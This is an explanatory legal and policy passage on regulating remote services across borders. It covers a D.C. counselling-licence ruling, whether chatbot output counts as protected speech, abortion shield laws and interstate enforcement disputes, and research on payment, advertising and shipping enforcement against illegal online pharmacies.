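In June 2026, Brokamp won *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Timothy Kelly followed *Chiles* in treating her counselling as speech. Even assuming that only intermediate scrutiny applied, he found that the D.C. rule failed both parts of the test.

The first part requires evidence of real harm that the law would reduce. After years of litigation, D.C. could not point to any poor care or unethical conduct by unlicensed counsellors there. Its own officials testified when the rule was adopted that they saw "no demonstrated public need" for it. D.C. also argued that more than a quarter of complaints to licensing boards nationwide involved unlicensed practice or other false claims. Kelly saw this as a sign that licence rules might not be working well.

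On the second part, Kelly thought that D.C. could simply have accepted Brokamp's Virginia licence. D.C.'s shortcut for counsellors licensed elsewhere still required a master's degree, normally five years of practice, proof of 3,500 hours of counselling, a national exam and a fee of several hundred dollars. D.C. admitted that it would have waived these requirements if Virginia had done the same for D.C. counsellors, which made it hard to argue that they protected clients. D.C. had also joined a counselling compact that would have let Brokamp practise there, and had asked the court to wait for it, but the compact was not yet in operation when Kelly ruled.

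The ruling protects only Brokamp. In *Further impact of Chiles v. Salazar US Supreme Court Case*, the National Association of Social Workers calls it narrow but also the first significant extension of *Chiles* to professional licensing. A commentary on Wake Forest University's counselling site objects that judges who focus on speech may undervalue the training that separates therapy from ordinary conversation. The Institute for Justice's *Virginia Counselor Wins Lawsuit Challenging District of Columbia's Restrictions on Teletherapy Sessions* (2026) calls the ruling a victory for "anyone who speaks for a living".

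The D.C. case is now before the federal appeals court there, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026). After her win, Brokamp said she would not yet feel comfortable taking a D.C. client because of possible appeals, according to WTOP's *Virginia counselor wins a D.C. licensing case based on free speech* (2026). Unlicensed practice in D.C. can bring a year in jail and a $10,000 fine. A professional with a career and licence to protect may obey a rule even after a judge has barred the government from enforcing it against her.

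### Why the results differ

The outcomes differed partly because the courts ruled at different stages of the lawsuits. The New York and New Jersey courts dismissed the complaints before either side had to produce evidence. Kelly ruled after both sides had gathered theirs, and D.C. had almost none. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, complained in a brief in the *Upsolve* case that the Second Circuit is inconsistent about requiring evidence under intermediate scrutiny. If D.C. had kept records of harm, or if MacDonald had shown that New Jersey's process was slow and expensive, either case might have gone the other way.

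Medical licensing goes back centuries, while the first state bill to license counsellors apparently passed only in 1976, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chiles*. The historical argument used to uphold New Jersey's rule would therefore be weaker for therapy.

These cases leave the client's state with most of its power. None of the courts doubted that it can regulate an adviser in another state, and even the court in Kelly accepted that it can license people who prescribe drugs or perform procedures. Brokamp won as someone another state had already examined and licensed. Her lawyers argue that no job consisting of speech, including law, should require a licence, but no ruling described here accepts that.

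### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Before an AI company can use any of these arguments, it has to show that a chatbot's words are protected speech. The issue came up in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had talked at length with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother alleged, among other things, that the app had presented itself to him as a licensed psychotherapist. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

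Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. This was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had reviewed it.

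The best argument for protecting AI answers as speech probably rests on the developers, who choose training data and write instructions that shape the answers, much as an editor shapes a magazine. But developers do not choose or even see most individual answers, and may be as surprised by them as the user. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, when she asked whether a platform that lets an AI model determine which posts are hateful has made an expressive choice of its own.

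Relying on users' right to listen avoids having to identify a speaker, and it could matter a great deal for services based abroad. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, but in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) it protected Americans' right to receive communist literature from other countries. An overseas chatbot company might have no speech rights, while its American users could still object to losing access. This argument may not extend to personal medical advice, since MacDonald's patients also made free-speech claims and lost.

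### A licence that software cannot get

If a chatbot's output is not speech, a state can ban unlicensed AI advice about as easily as it regulates any other product. If it is speech, the cases on human professionals suggest that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban on unlicensed medical advice, at least in the Third Circuit. That court's precedents bind federal judges in Pennsylvania, which has sued Character.AI over unlicensed medical practice by its chatbots. Hardiman expressly declined to define everything that medical licensing has traditionally covered, so it is unclear whether that tradition extends to software.

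The reasoning about burdens does not transfer well to software. MacDonald's claim failed largely because she could get a licence for $550. Software cannot get a licence at all, so a rule that requires only some paperwork from a doctor amounts to a complete ban on software. An operator could argue that this burdens far more speech than necessary.

A state could reasonably answer that the same rule also completely bars people who never went to medical school, and that courts have accepted this for more than a century. The operator can also have a licensed doctor check the advice. Kelly's alternative, accepting another state's licence, does not help an AI system that no state has licensed. The state would still need evidence that the advice causes harm, and D.C.'s loss shows the risk of taking that harm for granted.

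The line between public discussion and individual advice is also harder to draw for software. Anyone may publish a medical textbook for general readers, whereas a doctor applies judgement to one patient's circumstances. A chatbot that asks about a user's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis is doing something close to the doctor's job, but for millions of people at once, and often under a notice that it gives only general information. If courts accept that notice, licensing rules will cover very little AI advice, but if they ignore it, the rules could cover almost any health question typed into a general-purpose assistant.

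States have other options that fit software better, such as banning chatbots from claiming to hold a licence. This would work like D.C.'s separate rule against unlicensed people using the title "licensed professional counselor", which Brokamp did not challenge. The ban would be easier to defend because it targets deception, but it would not cover a system that openly says it is an AI and gives bad advice.

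Lawsuits for harm could fill some of that gap. The *Chiles* majority said that malpractice claims leave more room for speech than Colorado's ban did, because the patient has to prove an injury caused by substandard care. Such claims over AI advice would not require anyone to decide whether a model can hold a licence, but they would come only after somebody was hurt.

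## Abortion pills by telehealth and the shield laws

Under the usual rule that medicine is practised where the patient is, a New York doctor who prescribes abortion pills to a woman in Texas is practising in Texas, which bans them. New York's shield law instead treats the care as lawful if the doctor is in New York and follows New York law, and it forbids state officials to help Texas punish the doctor. The law is the clearest American example of a provider's jurisdiction refusing to cooperate with the patient's.

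The dispute dates from 2022, when the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* decision ended the constitutional right to abortion. Thirteen states now ban abortion throughout pregnancy, and eight have shield laws that specifically protect providers who prescribe to patients in those states, according to Henderson (2026), in *Abortion Shield Laws Face GOP Push at the Supreme Court*. After a remote consultation, the provider prescribes mifepristone, usually with misoprostol, and the patient receives the pills by post.

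### What a shield law contains

Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama, which all have abortion bans, set out the usual clauses of shield laws in their *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*. The motion asks the Supreme Court to strike such laws down. Not every shield law has all of these clauses.

- **No extradition.** The state will not hand over a provider whom another state has charged with a crime over protected care.
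- **No recognition of judgments.** Courts and clerks may not enforce another state's judgment over that care, which keeps the provider's house and bank account safe.
- **No professional discipline.** The medical board may not punish a doctor for posting pills to a state that bans them. Insurers may not refuse or cancel cover for the same reason, so a doctor does not lose the ability to practise that way either.
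- **No disclosure of records.** Officials and private organisations may not cooperate with out-of-state investigators, and abortion data in the state's prescription-monitoring database stay closed to them.
- **No name on the label.** The bottle can carry the name of the practice instead of the prescriber's. New York added this clause in February 2025, days after Louisiana indicted a doctor whose name was on a label.
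- **A right to sue back.** Providers can sue the people who take them to court over protected care. The three states call the possible liability "ruinous".

The three states argue that the clauses are effective because they work together. This seems right, since a doctor who was safe from extradition would probably stop prescribing if she could still lose her licence or her insurance. New York, Massachusetts and California are also outside the doctors' licensure compact, so a suspension in a member state does not automatically affect a licence in any of the three.

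### The judgment against Margaret Carpenter

Margaret Carpenter practises medicine in New Paltz, in Ulster County, New York. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued her in a Texas court for prescribing abortion pills to a woman near Dallas. On 14 February 2025 the court gave Texas a default judgment, which a plaintiff can get when the defendant does not answer the suit. Carpenter owed $113,000, including fees, according to JURIST's *Judge dismisses Texas bid to enforce abortion judgment against New York doctor*.

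To collect from someone in another state, a creditor normally files the judgment with a clerk there, and it then counts as a local judgment. Texas filed electronically, and Ulster County's acting clerk, Taylor Bruck, had to choose between an "accept" and a "reject" icon, according to Newsday. WAMC (2025) reported that Bruck rejected the filing under the shield law and promised to refuse any similar one. Texas sent a second demand in July, Bruck refused again, and Paxton took the clerk to court in New York. Justice David Gandin dismissed the case on 31 October 2025, ruling that Bruck had followed New York law (The Texas Tribune, 2025) and that Carpenter's services were "legally protected health activity" (Bloomberg Law's *NY Judge Rejects Texas’ Efforts to Collect Abortion Pill Fine*, 2025). Texas appealed in May 2026, according to Hoodline's *Texas Appeals As Ulster Clerk Stands Firm In Abortion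 Judgment Showdown* (2026).

Texas has a serious argument under the Constitution's "full faith and credit" clause, which requires states to honour each other's laws, records and judgments. The duty is strictest for judgments, and the Supreme Court said in *Baker v. General Motors* (1998) that a state cannot refuse to honour another state's judgment just because it offends local policy.

New York's best argument is probably an old exception that frees states from enforcing each other's penal laws. Under *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the test is whether a law punishes a wrong against the public or compensates an injured person. Texas sought the $100,000 as a penalty payable to the state, not as compensation for the patient, so the judgment looks penal. But it is still a civil judgment, and shield laws "may falter" against those, according to SCOCAblog, which covers California's Supreme Court.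 Carpenter could also argue that the Texas court had no jurisdiction over her, since a default judgment does not settle that question, but someone who sends prescriptions to Texas would have difficulty making that argument.

### Indictments and refused extraditions

In January 2025 Louisiana indicted Carpenter over pills prescribed to a Louisiana teenager. It later tried to extradite a California doctor, Remy Coeytaux, whom it accuses of mailing pills to a Louisiana woman. The governors of New York and California refused to extradite them.

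The governors have a better legal position than the clerk. Since 1987 federal courts have been able to order a governor to surrender a fugitive, but Carpenter was in New York the whole time, as The Nation (2025) stresses, so she is not legally a fugitive. Most states have adopted a uniform law under which a governor may surrender someone who committed a crime in another state without being in that state. Governors do not have to use this power, and shield laws can remove it.

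California's shield law left the governor to decide whether to extradite doctors to other states. Gavin Newsom said the state would "not ever" let other states punish its doctors. Of the two candidates to succeed him, Steve Hilton, a Republican, promised to honour extradition requests, and Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, promised to refuse them. An arrest warrant can remain in force after a governor leaves office, so a successor could grant a request that Newsom had refused. In July 2026 a bill to make refusal compulsory was in committee, according to *Lawmakers Look To Make Abortion Shield Laws Less Dependent on Who's Governor* (Fortiér, 2026).

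The indictments have probably limited the doctors' travel even without a trial, because a shield law protects them only in their home state. A doctor with a Louisiana warrant who changes planes in Texas or takes a holiday in Florida risks arrest, and the governor there could choose to send them to Louisiana.

### Suits by private citizens and in federal court

Texas has also turned enforcement over to private citizens. House Bill 7, which took effect in December 2025, lets them sue people who make, prescribe or mail abortion pills for Texans and claim at least $100,000. They cannot sue the woman who takes the pills. Plaintiffs who are not related to the foetus keep a tenth of the money and must give the rest to charity.

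A plaintiff who wins under this law still has to collect in the provider's state, where the shield law requires clerks to refuse the judgment and may let the provider sue the plaintiff in turn. The *Huntington* test could give some of these plaintiffs a better chance than Texas had. A man who says the pills ended his partner's pregnancy is seeking compensation, at least in form, while a stranger who collects $10,000 seems closer to enforcing a public punishment.

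In *Louisiana v. Nouhavandi*, the opponents avoid state courts. On 30 September 2026, Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama sued 30 out-of-state providers and their officers in federal court in Louisiana. The states accuse the providers of false advertising and other misconduct that harmed patients, according to ABC News' *3 GOP states go to US Supreme Court* (2026). The defendants include Coeytaux and the Massachusetts Medication Abortion Access Project.

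The choice of court could matter a great deal. The winner of a money judgment in one federal court can register it in another without needing a county clerk to accept it, and New York cannot order federal judges to reject it. SCOCAblog also gives a federal judgment better odds of enforcement than a state one. The case is only two months old and has produced no judgment. The plaintiffs sued as many providers as they could identify, but one clause of the shield laws has already hindered them by making providers hard to identify.

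### How many pills still arrive

Enforcement has not visibly reduced the supply. Providers were supplying 14,870 abortions a month under shield laws by December 2025, according to the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount report, April 2022 to December 2025* (2026). The society, an academic association of clinicians and researchers that supports access to abortion, collects monthly counts from clinics and online providers.

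| Period | Abortions a month under shield laws |
|---|---|
| Report on 2024 | 12,330 (average) |
| June 2025 | 14,770 |
| December 2025 | 14,870 |

The first figure comes from Axios' *Post-Dobbs abortions continue to increase* (2025) and the second from the Society of Family Planning's *#WeCount report, April 2022 to June 2025* (2025). Growth seems to have nearly stopped in the second half of 2025. Fear of prosecution could explain that, or the service could have already reached most of the people who wanted it. The society revised its national totals down between the last two reports, for example from 95,300 to 92,400 abortions a month in 2024, so the June figure may be too high and the later growth may be larger than it looks.

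The society counts pills that providers prescribe, dispense or post, but cannot tell how many people take them. It estimated 22% of abortions in 2025 because providers did not report them all. But it leaves out pills from websites and volunteer networks outside the US healthcare system, so the total flow of pills is larger.

The effect differs a lot between states. Telehealth provided 97–100% of the abortions inside states with total bans in 2025, according to a Society of Family Planning press release (2026). Louisiana and Texas had more abortions than before *Dobbs*. In Mississippi the monthly number rose from under 350 in April 2022 to over 600 in December 2025, according to Ms. magazine's *Abortion Rates Continue to Climb as Telehealth Reshapes Post-Dobbs America* (2026). But Idaho, Indiana and Tennessee were still well below their 2022 numbers. Some of their residents will have travelled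 to clinics elsewhere, which the count does not show.

The lawsuit by Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama also uses #WeCount data, putting abortions at about 1,000 a month in Louisiana, 700 in Alabama and 300 in Arkansas. Another research group, the Guttmacher Institute, counted 9,350 telehealth abortions in Louisiana in 2025, or about 780 a month. The two groups may have used different methods or periods, but on either count the ban has not stopped abortion in Louisiana.

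### Louisiana v. New York

On the day they sued the providers, the same three states asked the Supreme Court to let them sue New York, Massachusetts and California. A state can sue another state directly in the Supreme Court, but it needs the justices' permission, which they often refuse. In 2016 they refused permission to Nebraska and Oklahoma, which had complained about marijuana arriving from Colorado, where it was legal.

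Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama make four claims, and want the Court to declare the shield laws invalid and stop officials from enforcing them.

The claim under the Full Faith and Credit Clause is probably the best of the four. It is strongest against the provision on judgments, for the same reasons that help Texas against the Ulster County clerk. It is weaker against the other provisions, because the Constitution rarely requires a state to apply another state's statute instead of its own. The plaintiffs also lack the most useful example, because the judgment that New York refused to file belongs to Texas, which is not a plaintiff.

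The second claim rests on the equal sovereignty of the states. The Supreme Court relied on that principle in 2013 to strike down part of the Voting Rights Act, which had put elections in some states but not others under federal supervision. Using the principle to limit what one state does to another would extend it well beyond that case.

The third is public nuisance under federal common law, which the Court developed in disputes over sewage and smoke that crossed state lines. According to Henderson, the complaint compares mailing the pills to sending anthrax and mail bombs. Even if a court accepted some version of that comparison, the plaintiffs would still have to show that protecting the people who mail the pills is also a nuisance, because New York does not mail any itself.

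The fourth relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state interference with interstate trade that MacDonald invoked without success against New Jersey.

In their *Brief in Opposition* of 30 November 2026, the defendant states, New York, Massachusetts and California, asked the Court to refuse the case. They first argue that other courts can decide these questions. Lawsuits are already under way, including Texas's appeal in New York and the case against the 30 providers. ABC News reported that Mary Ziegler, a legal scholar who writes about abortion, thinks the plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they had first asked the highest court of one of the three states to make its officials cooperate. The plaintiffs reply that suing providers is not enough, because the shield laws would still contribute to the harm.

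The defendants also argue that the plaintiffs lack standing to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. They say the plaintiffs cannot challenge dozens of separate provisions as a single unit and have not shown that these provisions cause the abortions. The plaintiffs' view that the provisions work together describes the laws well, but it is a weakness in court because a judge may want to know what harm the insurance rule does by itself.

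The timing somewhat supports the plaintiffs' argument on causation. Providers began mailing pills under shield laws in July 2023, and the number has grown greatly since. But the society has no earlier figures for comparison, and some of the patients would presumably have otherwise bought pills from foreign websites or got them from volunteers.

Both sides say they are defending *Dobbs*. The plaintiffs argue that it let each state's citizens decide on abortion, and that New York is now deciding for Louisiana. The defendants argue that it let them protect care that is legal within their borders. The dispute depends largely on where a telehealth abortion takes place, since the doctor works in New York and the patient takes the pills in Louisiana. Licensing law favours Louisiana because it depends on where the patient is, while extradition law favours New York because it depends on whether the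 accused fled. Neither answer is obviously wrong, and the Supreme Court has never had to choose between them for a service like this.

Eighteen other Republican attorneys general and 52 Republican members of Congress have filed briefs supporting the plaintiffs. As of 3 December 2026, the Court had not said whether it would take the case. A win for the plaintiffs would expose providers to judgments in their home states, but it might not lead to any extraditions, because even without the shield laws, governors could refuse to surrender a doctor who had never been to Louisiana.

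### The route through the FDA

Louisiana can also try to stop the pills through federal law, without New York's cooperation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves medicines, used to require patients to get mifepristone in person. It dropped that rule under President Biden, and Louisiana sued it over the change in October 2025, as Law360 (2025) reported. If the rule came back, posting the pills would break federal law, which federal officials can enforce inside New York. A shield law would be no defence because federal law overrides state law.

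Louisiana first has to show that the FDA's decision injured it. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge by anti-abortion doctors because they could not show that they had been injured. *La. Says Mailed Abortion Pills Harm State Budget, Sovereignty* (McKay, 2026) reports that Louisiana claims financial and other harm. *A Louisiana case could upend telehealth abortion. What exactly is it?* (Simmons-Duffin, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court kept access by mail in place in May 2026 while the case continued, and that a federal appeals court was still considering the case in September. The FDA could also change the rule without a court order. It is reviewing its rules on the drug, although its scientists have repeatedly found the two-drug treatment safe and effective.

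Federal action would also end the service for patients in states that allow telehealth abortions. Shield laws covered 54% of telehealth abortions in December 2025, and the rest, roughly 12,700 a month, went to these patients. However, the rule applies only to mifepristone, so providers could still mail misoprostol alone, which also ends pregnancies but works somewhat less well.

### What is particular to abortion

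Few governments would do this much for a remote provider. New York's leaders protect the doctors because they think the doctors are doing something good, and they say so in public. Money can also be a reason, as in Malta, which refuses to recognise some foreign judgments against its gambling companies. But most governments that host remote providers have no strong view about the service and might well cooperate if another government asked firmly enough.

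Unlike most providers who work from a friendlier jurisdiction, the doctors also hold ordinary licences, and their boards can still discipline them because the shield covers prescribing across the border but not careless treatment. A patient in Louisiana who receives the wrong drug can complain to a regulator in New York, while someone who buys from an anonymous foreign website usually has nobody to complain to.

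Shield laws are necessary only because American states normally help each other. New York had to pass a statute to let its clerks refuse a Texas judgment. A foreign country can usually decline to enforce an American penalty without any special law, and no court has authority over both governments. The federal legal routes Louisiana is now trying would therefore be much less useful against a provider abroad.

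Several of the clauses would also be of little use to a service run by an AI agent, because software cannot be imprisoned or lose a medical licence. A state that wanted to protect such a service would care most about the clauses on judgments and records, although the people who run the company would still want protection from extradition.

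## Illegal online pharmacies

Illegal online pharmacies sell prescription drugs without a valid prescription or ship them to countries that haven't approved them, and many do both. Unlike the New York doctors who post abortion pills to Texas, most of these pharmacies have no licence that a regulator could revoke and no address that it could visit. Regulators can seldom reach the people who run them, so they have mostly put pressure on intermediaries such as banks and parcel carriers.

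American law tightly restricts these sellers. Importing prescription drugs for American consumers is almost always unlawful, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Google Forfeits $500 Million Generated by Online Ads & Prescription Drug Sales*, because the FDA cannot vouch for drugs it has not approved. An online questionnaire does not replace a prescription from a treating doctor, and for controlled drugs the Ryan Haight Act of 2008 also generally requires an in-person examination.

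### One order, six countries

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traces what happened when a buyer clicked on an October 2010 spam email advertising discounted Viagra.

1. A network of hijacked computers sent the email, which linked to a web address that somebody had registered in Russia nine days earlier.
2. A name server in China directed the buyer's browser to a web server in Brazil.
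3. The Brazilian machine displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express, a brand of a Russian business called Mailien.
4. A checkout page on a server in Turkey took the card details.
5. The bank that had issued the buyer's card sent the money to the shop's bank, Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan.
6. Ten days later a padded envelope of tablets arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

Mailien is an affiliate programme that provides the shop design, card processing, customer service and drugs, while independent advertisers (the affiliates) bring in customers by spamming or manipulating search results. The advertisers usually earn 30–40% of each sale. This makes the business hard to shut down, because a programme that loses an advertiser has hundreds of others, and an advertiser whose programme closes can send the same customers to a competitor.

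### Which steps are hard to replace

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to find the step with the fewest substitutes. They collected nearly a billion spam links over three months, visited the sites automatically and sorted the shops into 45 affiliate programmes, of which 30 sold drugs and the rest sold pirated software or fake luxury goods. They then attempted 120 purchases, using cards from an issuer that told them which bank received each payment. Of these, 76 were authorised, 56 went through and 49 orders arrived.

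Most of the steps were cheap to replace, and suppliers seemed plentiful. A domain could cost less than a dollar when bought in bulk. A thousand hijacked computers cost about $200 in Western countries and $5–10 in Asia, and a server whose owner ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month.

Banks were much scarcer, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. To accept cards, a shop needs an "acquiring" bank, which receives the money through Visa or Mastercard and is liable if customers demand refunds. Few banks will knowingly take that risk for an online pharmacy. The researchers could not find even a middleman who would open an account in under five days, and such middlemen withhold part of the revenue in case of trouble.

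That figure weights each programme by the volume of spam advertising it, not by its sales. It also relies on the assumption that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases mostly confirmed, and it covers only sellers who advertised by spam. But when the researchers continued making test purchases for another four months, they found only one new bank, which suggests that the shortage of banks was real.

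They proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the few banks that served these shops, much as some already refused online gambling payments. A few test purchases could update the list of these banks faster than a pharmacy could find a new one.

### Inside the business

A feud between two Russian affiliate businesses gave researchers an unusual look at their accounts. Hackers leaked records from GlavMed and its sister programme SpamIt, and from their rival RX-Promotion. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) uses these records to analyse more than $185 million in sales from 2007 to 2010. The researchers had placed test orders with all three programmes and found every one in the records, which is evidence that the leaked data was not forged.

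Together, the programmes had more than a million customers. About 75% of GlavMed and SpamIt orders came from the United States, and drugs for erectile dysfunction and similar products brought in 75–82% of their drug revenue. Customers probably came partly for the lower prices. Ten Viagra tablets cost $193.99 from a legitimate seller, while the median price for ten tablets of the same active ingredient was $42.57 at GlavMed and $23.40 at RX-Promotion, before postage.

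Repeat orders made up 27% of GlavMed's revenue and 38% of SpamIt's, which suggests that these sites did send drugs to customers. Repeat orders don't show that the drugs were safe, since customers cannot test a tablet's contents, and some were probably dependent on what they bought. Opioids and other controlled drugs produced nearly half of RX-Promotion's revenue while it could take card payments for them.

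RX-Promotion's balance sheet for March to September 2010 shows why some forms of enforcement hurt more than others.

| Where the revenue went | Share |
|---|---|
| Commissions to advertisers | 38.1% |
| Drugs and postage | 17.6% |
| Payment processing | 13.2% |
| Domains and servers | 2.3% |
| Other costs, including fines and "lobbying" | 12.4% |
| Profit | 16.3% |

The programme spent $114,000 on domains and made a profit of about $1.3 million. If authorities had closed its sites without reducing its sales, its spending on domains would have had to rise roughly twelvefold to wipe out that profit.

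Losing a bank was much worse. In May 2010 a complaint from Visa led an Icelandic bank to close the accounts that RX-Promotion used for controlled drugs. RX-Promotion's sales dropped, its fines rose, and it made a loss in at least one month. Twelve weeks later its payment company had opened new accounts in Azerbaijan, and the sales resumed. One complaint could therefore do serious damage, but somebody had to be ready to complain again when the accounts moved to another bank.

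### When banks closed the accounts

In 2010, drug and software companies began systematically buying their own products from suspect sites and reporting the purchases to the card networks. The network identified the shop's bank and told it to act or face fines. In 2011, Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks that took on new ones to have $100 million in capital.

For *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues attempted 676 purchases over two years from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 programmes selling pirated software. Of these, 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. The researchers also obtained the dates of about 170 complaints, and in nearly every case the account complained about disappeared within 30 days.

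They then looked at what happened to the next purchase from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use. The combined figures for pharmacies and software suggest that the complaints were effective, but the figures for pharmacies alone are less encouraging.

| Next purchase from a pharmacy programme | Account with no complaint (141) | Account with a complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% |
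| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% |

Complaints clearly forced pharmacies to leave their banks, but these numbers show no sign that complaints put them out of business, since purchases stopped about as often without one. With only 32 accounts, the gap between 13% and 18% is too small to be meaningful. Moving was still expensive, because a programme could forfeit the money its old bank had withheld, often more than $1 million. One advertiser complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm", and some pharmacy programmes did close.

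Software sellers fared much worse than the pharmacies, and 38% of the accounts that drew complaints led to no further successful purchase. This was probably because one software manufacturer went after every programme it could find and then each new account, which left banks little reason to accept these customers. Nobody pursued the pharmacies as thoroughly, and they had more money and more ways to adapt.

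Some of their adaptations were fairly ingenious:

- Fourteen programmes telephoned customers before processing their orders, which made test purchases more laborious.
- One began to demand a scan of a prescription, apparently to keep investigators out. Others wanted photo identification, and an advertiser for one of these reported that only about 10% of orders now went through.
- Shops disguised their payments as sales of cosmetics or groceries. About 10% of pharmacy payments had the wrong category code in 2010, and close to 70% did by mid-2012.
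- One site hid its Visa option from American visitors but still showed it to Europeans, which is geoblocking aimed at the investigators.
- Several replaced branded drugs with generic versions, because only the brand's owner could complain.

These measures are expensive for the pharmacies and also drive away customers, because anything that makes an illegal shop harder for investigators to use tends to put off ordinary buyers too. This loss of customers may be the most lasting effect of the complaints.

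All three studies are old, and the banks they name may have stopped handling pharmacy payments long ago. Later work supports the general idea more than the numbers. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments also restricted services that take websites offline for a fee. Google (2015) listed the disruption of illegal pharmacies' payments among its academic partners' successes, but it had helped to support *Click Trajectories* and was hardly neutral. Neither work repeats the test purchases from pharmacies, so the claim that a handful of banks serve nearly the whole market should be limited to 2010.

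### Closing websites

The best-known police effort against these pharmacies is Operation Pangea, which INTERPOL has run since 2008. In each round, police, customs and health agencies in dozens of countries seize parcels and close sites at the same time, usually for a week or two.

| Operation | Arrests | Sites, links and accounts closed or disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 859 | 3,671 |
| 2023 | 72 | 1,300 |
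| 2025 | nearly 800 | about 13,000 |
| 2026 | 269 | about 5,700 |

The 2018 figures come from INTERPOL's *Illicit online pharmaceuticals*, the 2023 figures from GMP Publishing's *Operation Pangea XVI*, the 2025 figures from Euronews (2025), and the latest from INTERPOL's *Global crackdown on illicit pharmaceuticals sees USD 15.5 million in seizures* (2026). These figures measure police activity better than they measure the trade. The operations differ in length, and the 2026 total includes social media pages and automated bots as well as websites. Countries' contributions also vary widely. The Danish Medicines Agency, for example, reported six websites to the police in 2026 (*Operation Pangea XVIII*, 2026).

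These totals don't show how many sellers were back a month later under another name, but most probably could be. Levchenko and colleagues cite their own earlier study of crackdowns by domain registrars, in which spammers easily moved their business elsewhere. A shop needs only one registrar that ignores complaints, and about 900 were accredited at the time, although that was few enough for registrars to look like a promising target (a single Russian one had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains in their data).

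The seizures are also small compared with the trade. INTERPOL valued global sales of illicit medicines at $4.4 billion in 2022, and the drugs seized in the 2026 operation were worth $15.5 million, or about 0.4% of that. Pangea's arrests and the 392 investigations it started in 2026 probably do more good than the closures, since software can replace a domain in minutes but can't replace an experienced organiser.

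### Google's advertisements

Search engines sold advertisements that sent customers to illegal pharmacies. According to the Justice Department, Google knew by 2003 that shipping prescription drugs from Canada to American consumers was generally illegal. Google blocked pharmacies in other countries from advertising to Americans but let Canadian pharmacies continue, and its staff helped some of the Canadian pharmacies improve their advertisements until 2009.

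The case against Google began after a man wanted for an unrelated fraud fled to Mexico and started selling drugs through Google ads. After his capture, he told investigators how he had done it, and they set up undercover sites to see whether Google would advertise them too. In 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million, more than it had earned from the ads. The sum covered both its revenue from Canadian pharmacies' ads and those pharmacies' revenue from American customers.

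After learning of the investigation in 2009, and well before it paid, Google began to require pharmacy advertisers to hold a certificate from the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), whose programme inspects pharmacies and does not certify Canadian online ones. Google's policy *Prescription drug services* now allows advertisements for these services in about 30 countries and territories. Advertisers need Google's approval, and some must first obtain accreditation from an outside body such as NABP or the private company LegitScript. In April 2026 Google (2026) extended the scheme to pharmacies in India.

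One prosecution changed the behaviour of a company that nearly every online shopper uses, and the change has lasted more than 15 years without another case of that size. It is probably the most durable result of any case against an intermediary in the illegal online pharmacy trade.

Rules on paid advertisements do not cover ordinary search results, which pharmacies could also use to reach customers. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2011) checked the results for 218 drug-related searches every day for nine months in 2010 and 2011, after Google had tightened its rules. About a third of the results were hacked websites that redirected visitors to pharmacies. The highest-earning advertiser in the *PharmaLeaks* records made $4.6 million through the web, not through spam.

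### UPS and FedEx

Prosecutors used similar reasoning against parcel carriers, with much less consistent results. UPS had known since 2003 that internet pharmacies used it to deliver drugs without valid prescriptions, according to a government statement quoted by Courthouse News. In 2013 it avoided prosecution by agreeing to forfeit $40 million that such pharmacies had paid it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UPS Agrees To Forfeit $40 Million In Payments From Illicit Online Pharmacies* (2013). It also had to run a compliance programme for two years under an independent auditor, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *UPS settles with DoJ over facilitating illicit online pharmacy shipments*.

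FedEx refused to settle. A 2014 indictment accused it of conspiring with two online pharmacies, and prosecutors later added money-laundering charges, according to *DOJ Drops Case Against FedEx Midtrial* (2016) by Skadden, the law firm that defended FedEx. The government planned to use company emails to show that managers knew some drivers faced demands for drugs. It dropped the whole case in June 2016, one week into the trial.

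The judge, Charles Breyer, called FedEx "factually innocent". He said the company had repeatedly asked the Drug Enforcement Administration to name a customer that was shipping illegal drugs, so that it could stop serving that customer (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2016). FedEx argued that identifying illegal pharmacies was the government's job. This seems fair for a carrier, which sees a sealed box and an address, whereas Google could read the advertisements it was selling. The argument also casts some doubt on the UPS settlement, since no court tested the accusations behind it.

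Prosecutors used UPS and FedEx receipts as evidence in the trial of Chris Napoli, who ran an online pharmacy called Safescripts Online, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *UPS to pay $40 million for illegal drug deliveries*. In 2013, the court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $24 million that the pharmacy had earned between 2004 and 2006.

Private carriers also matter less when the drugs come from abroad. The supplier in Chennai sent its tablets through the international post, so a compliance programme at UPS would not have stopped them. Customs officers can open such parcels, but the volume makes them hard to inspect. In the 2018 Pangea operation alone, officers inspected almost a million packages in a week.

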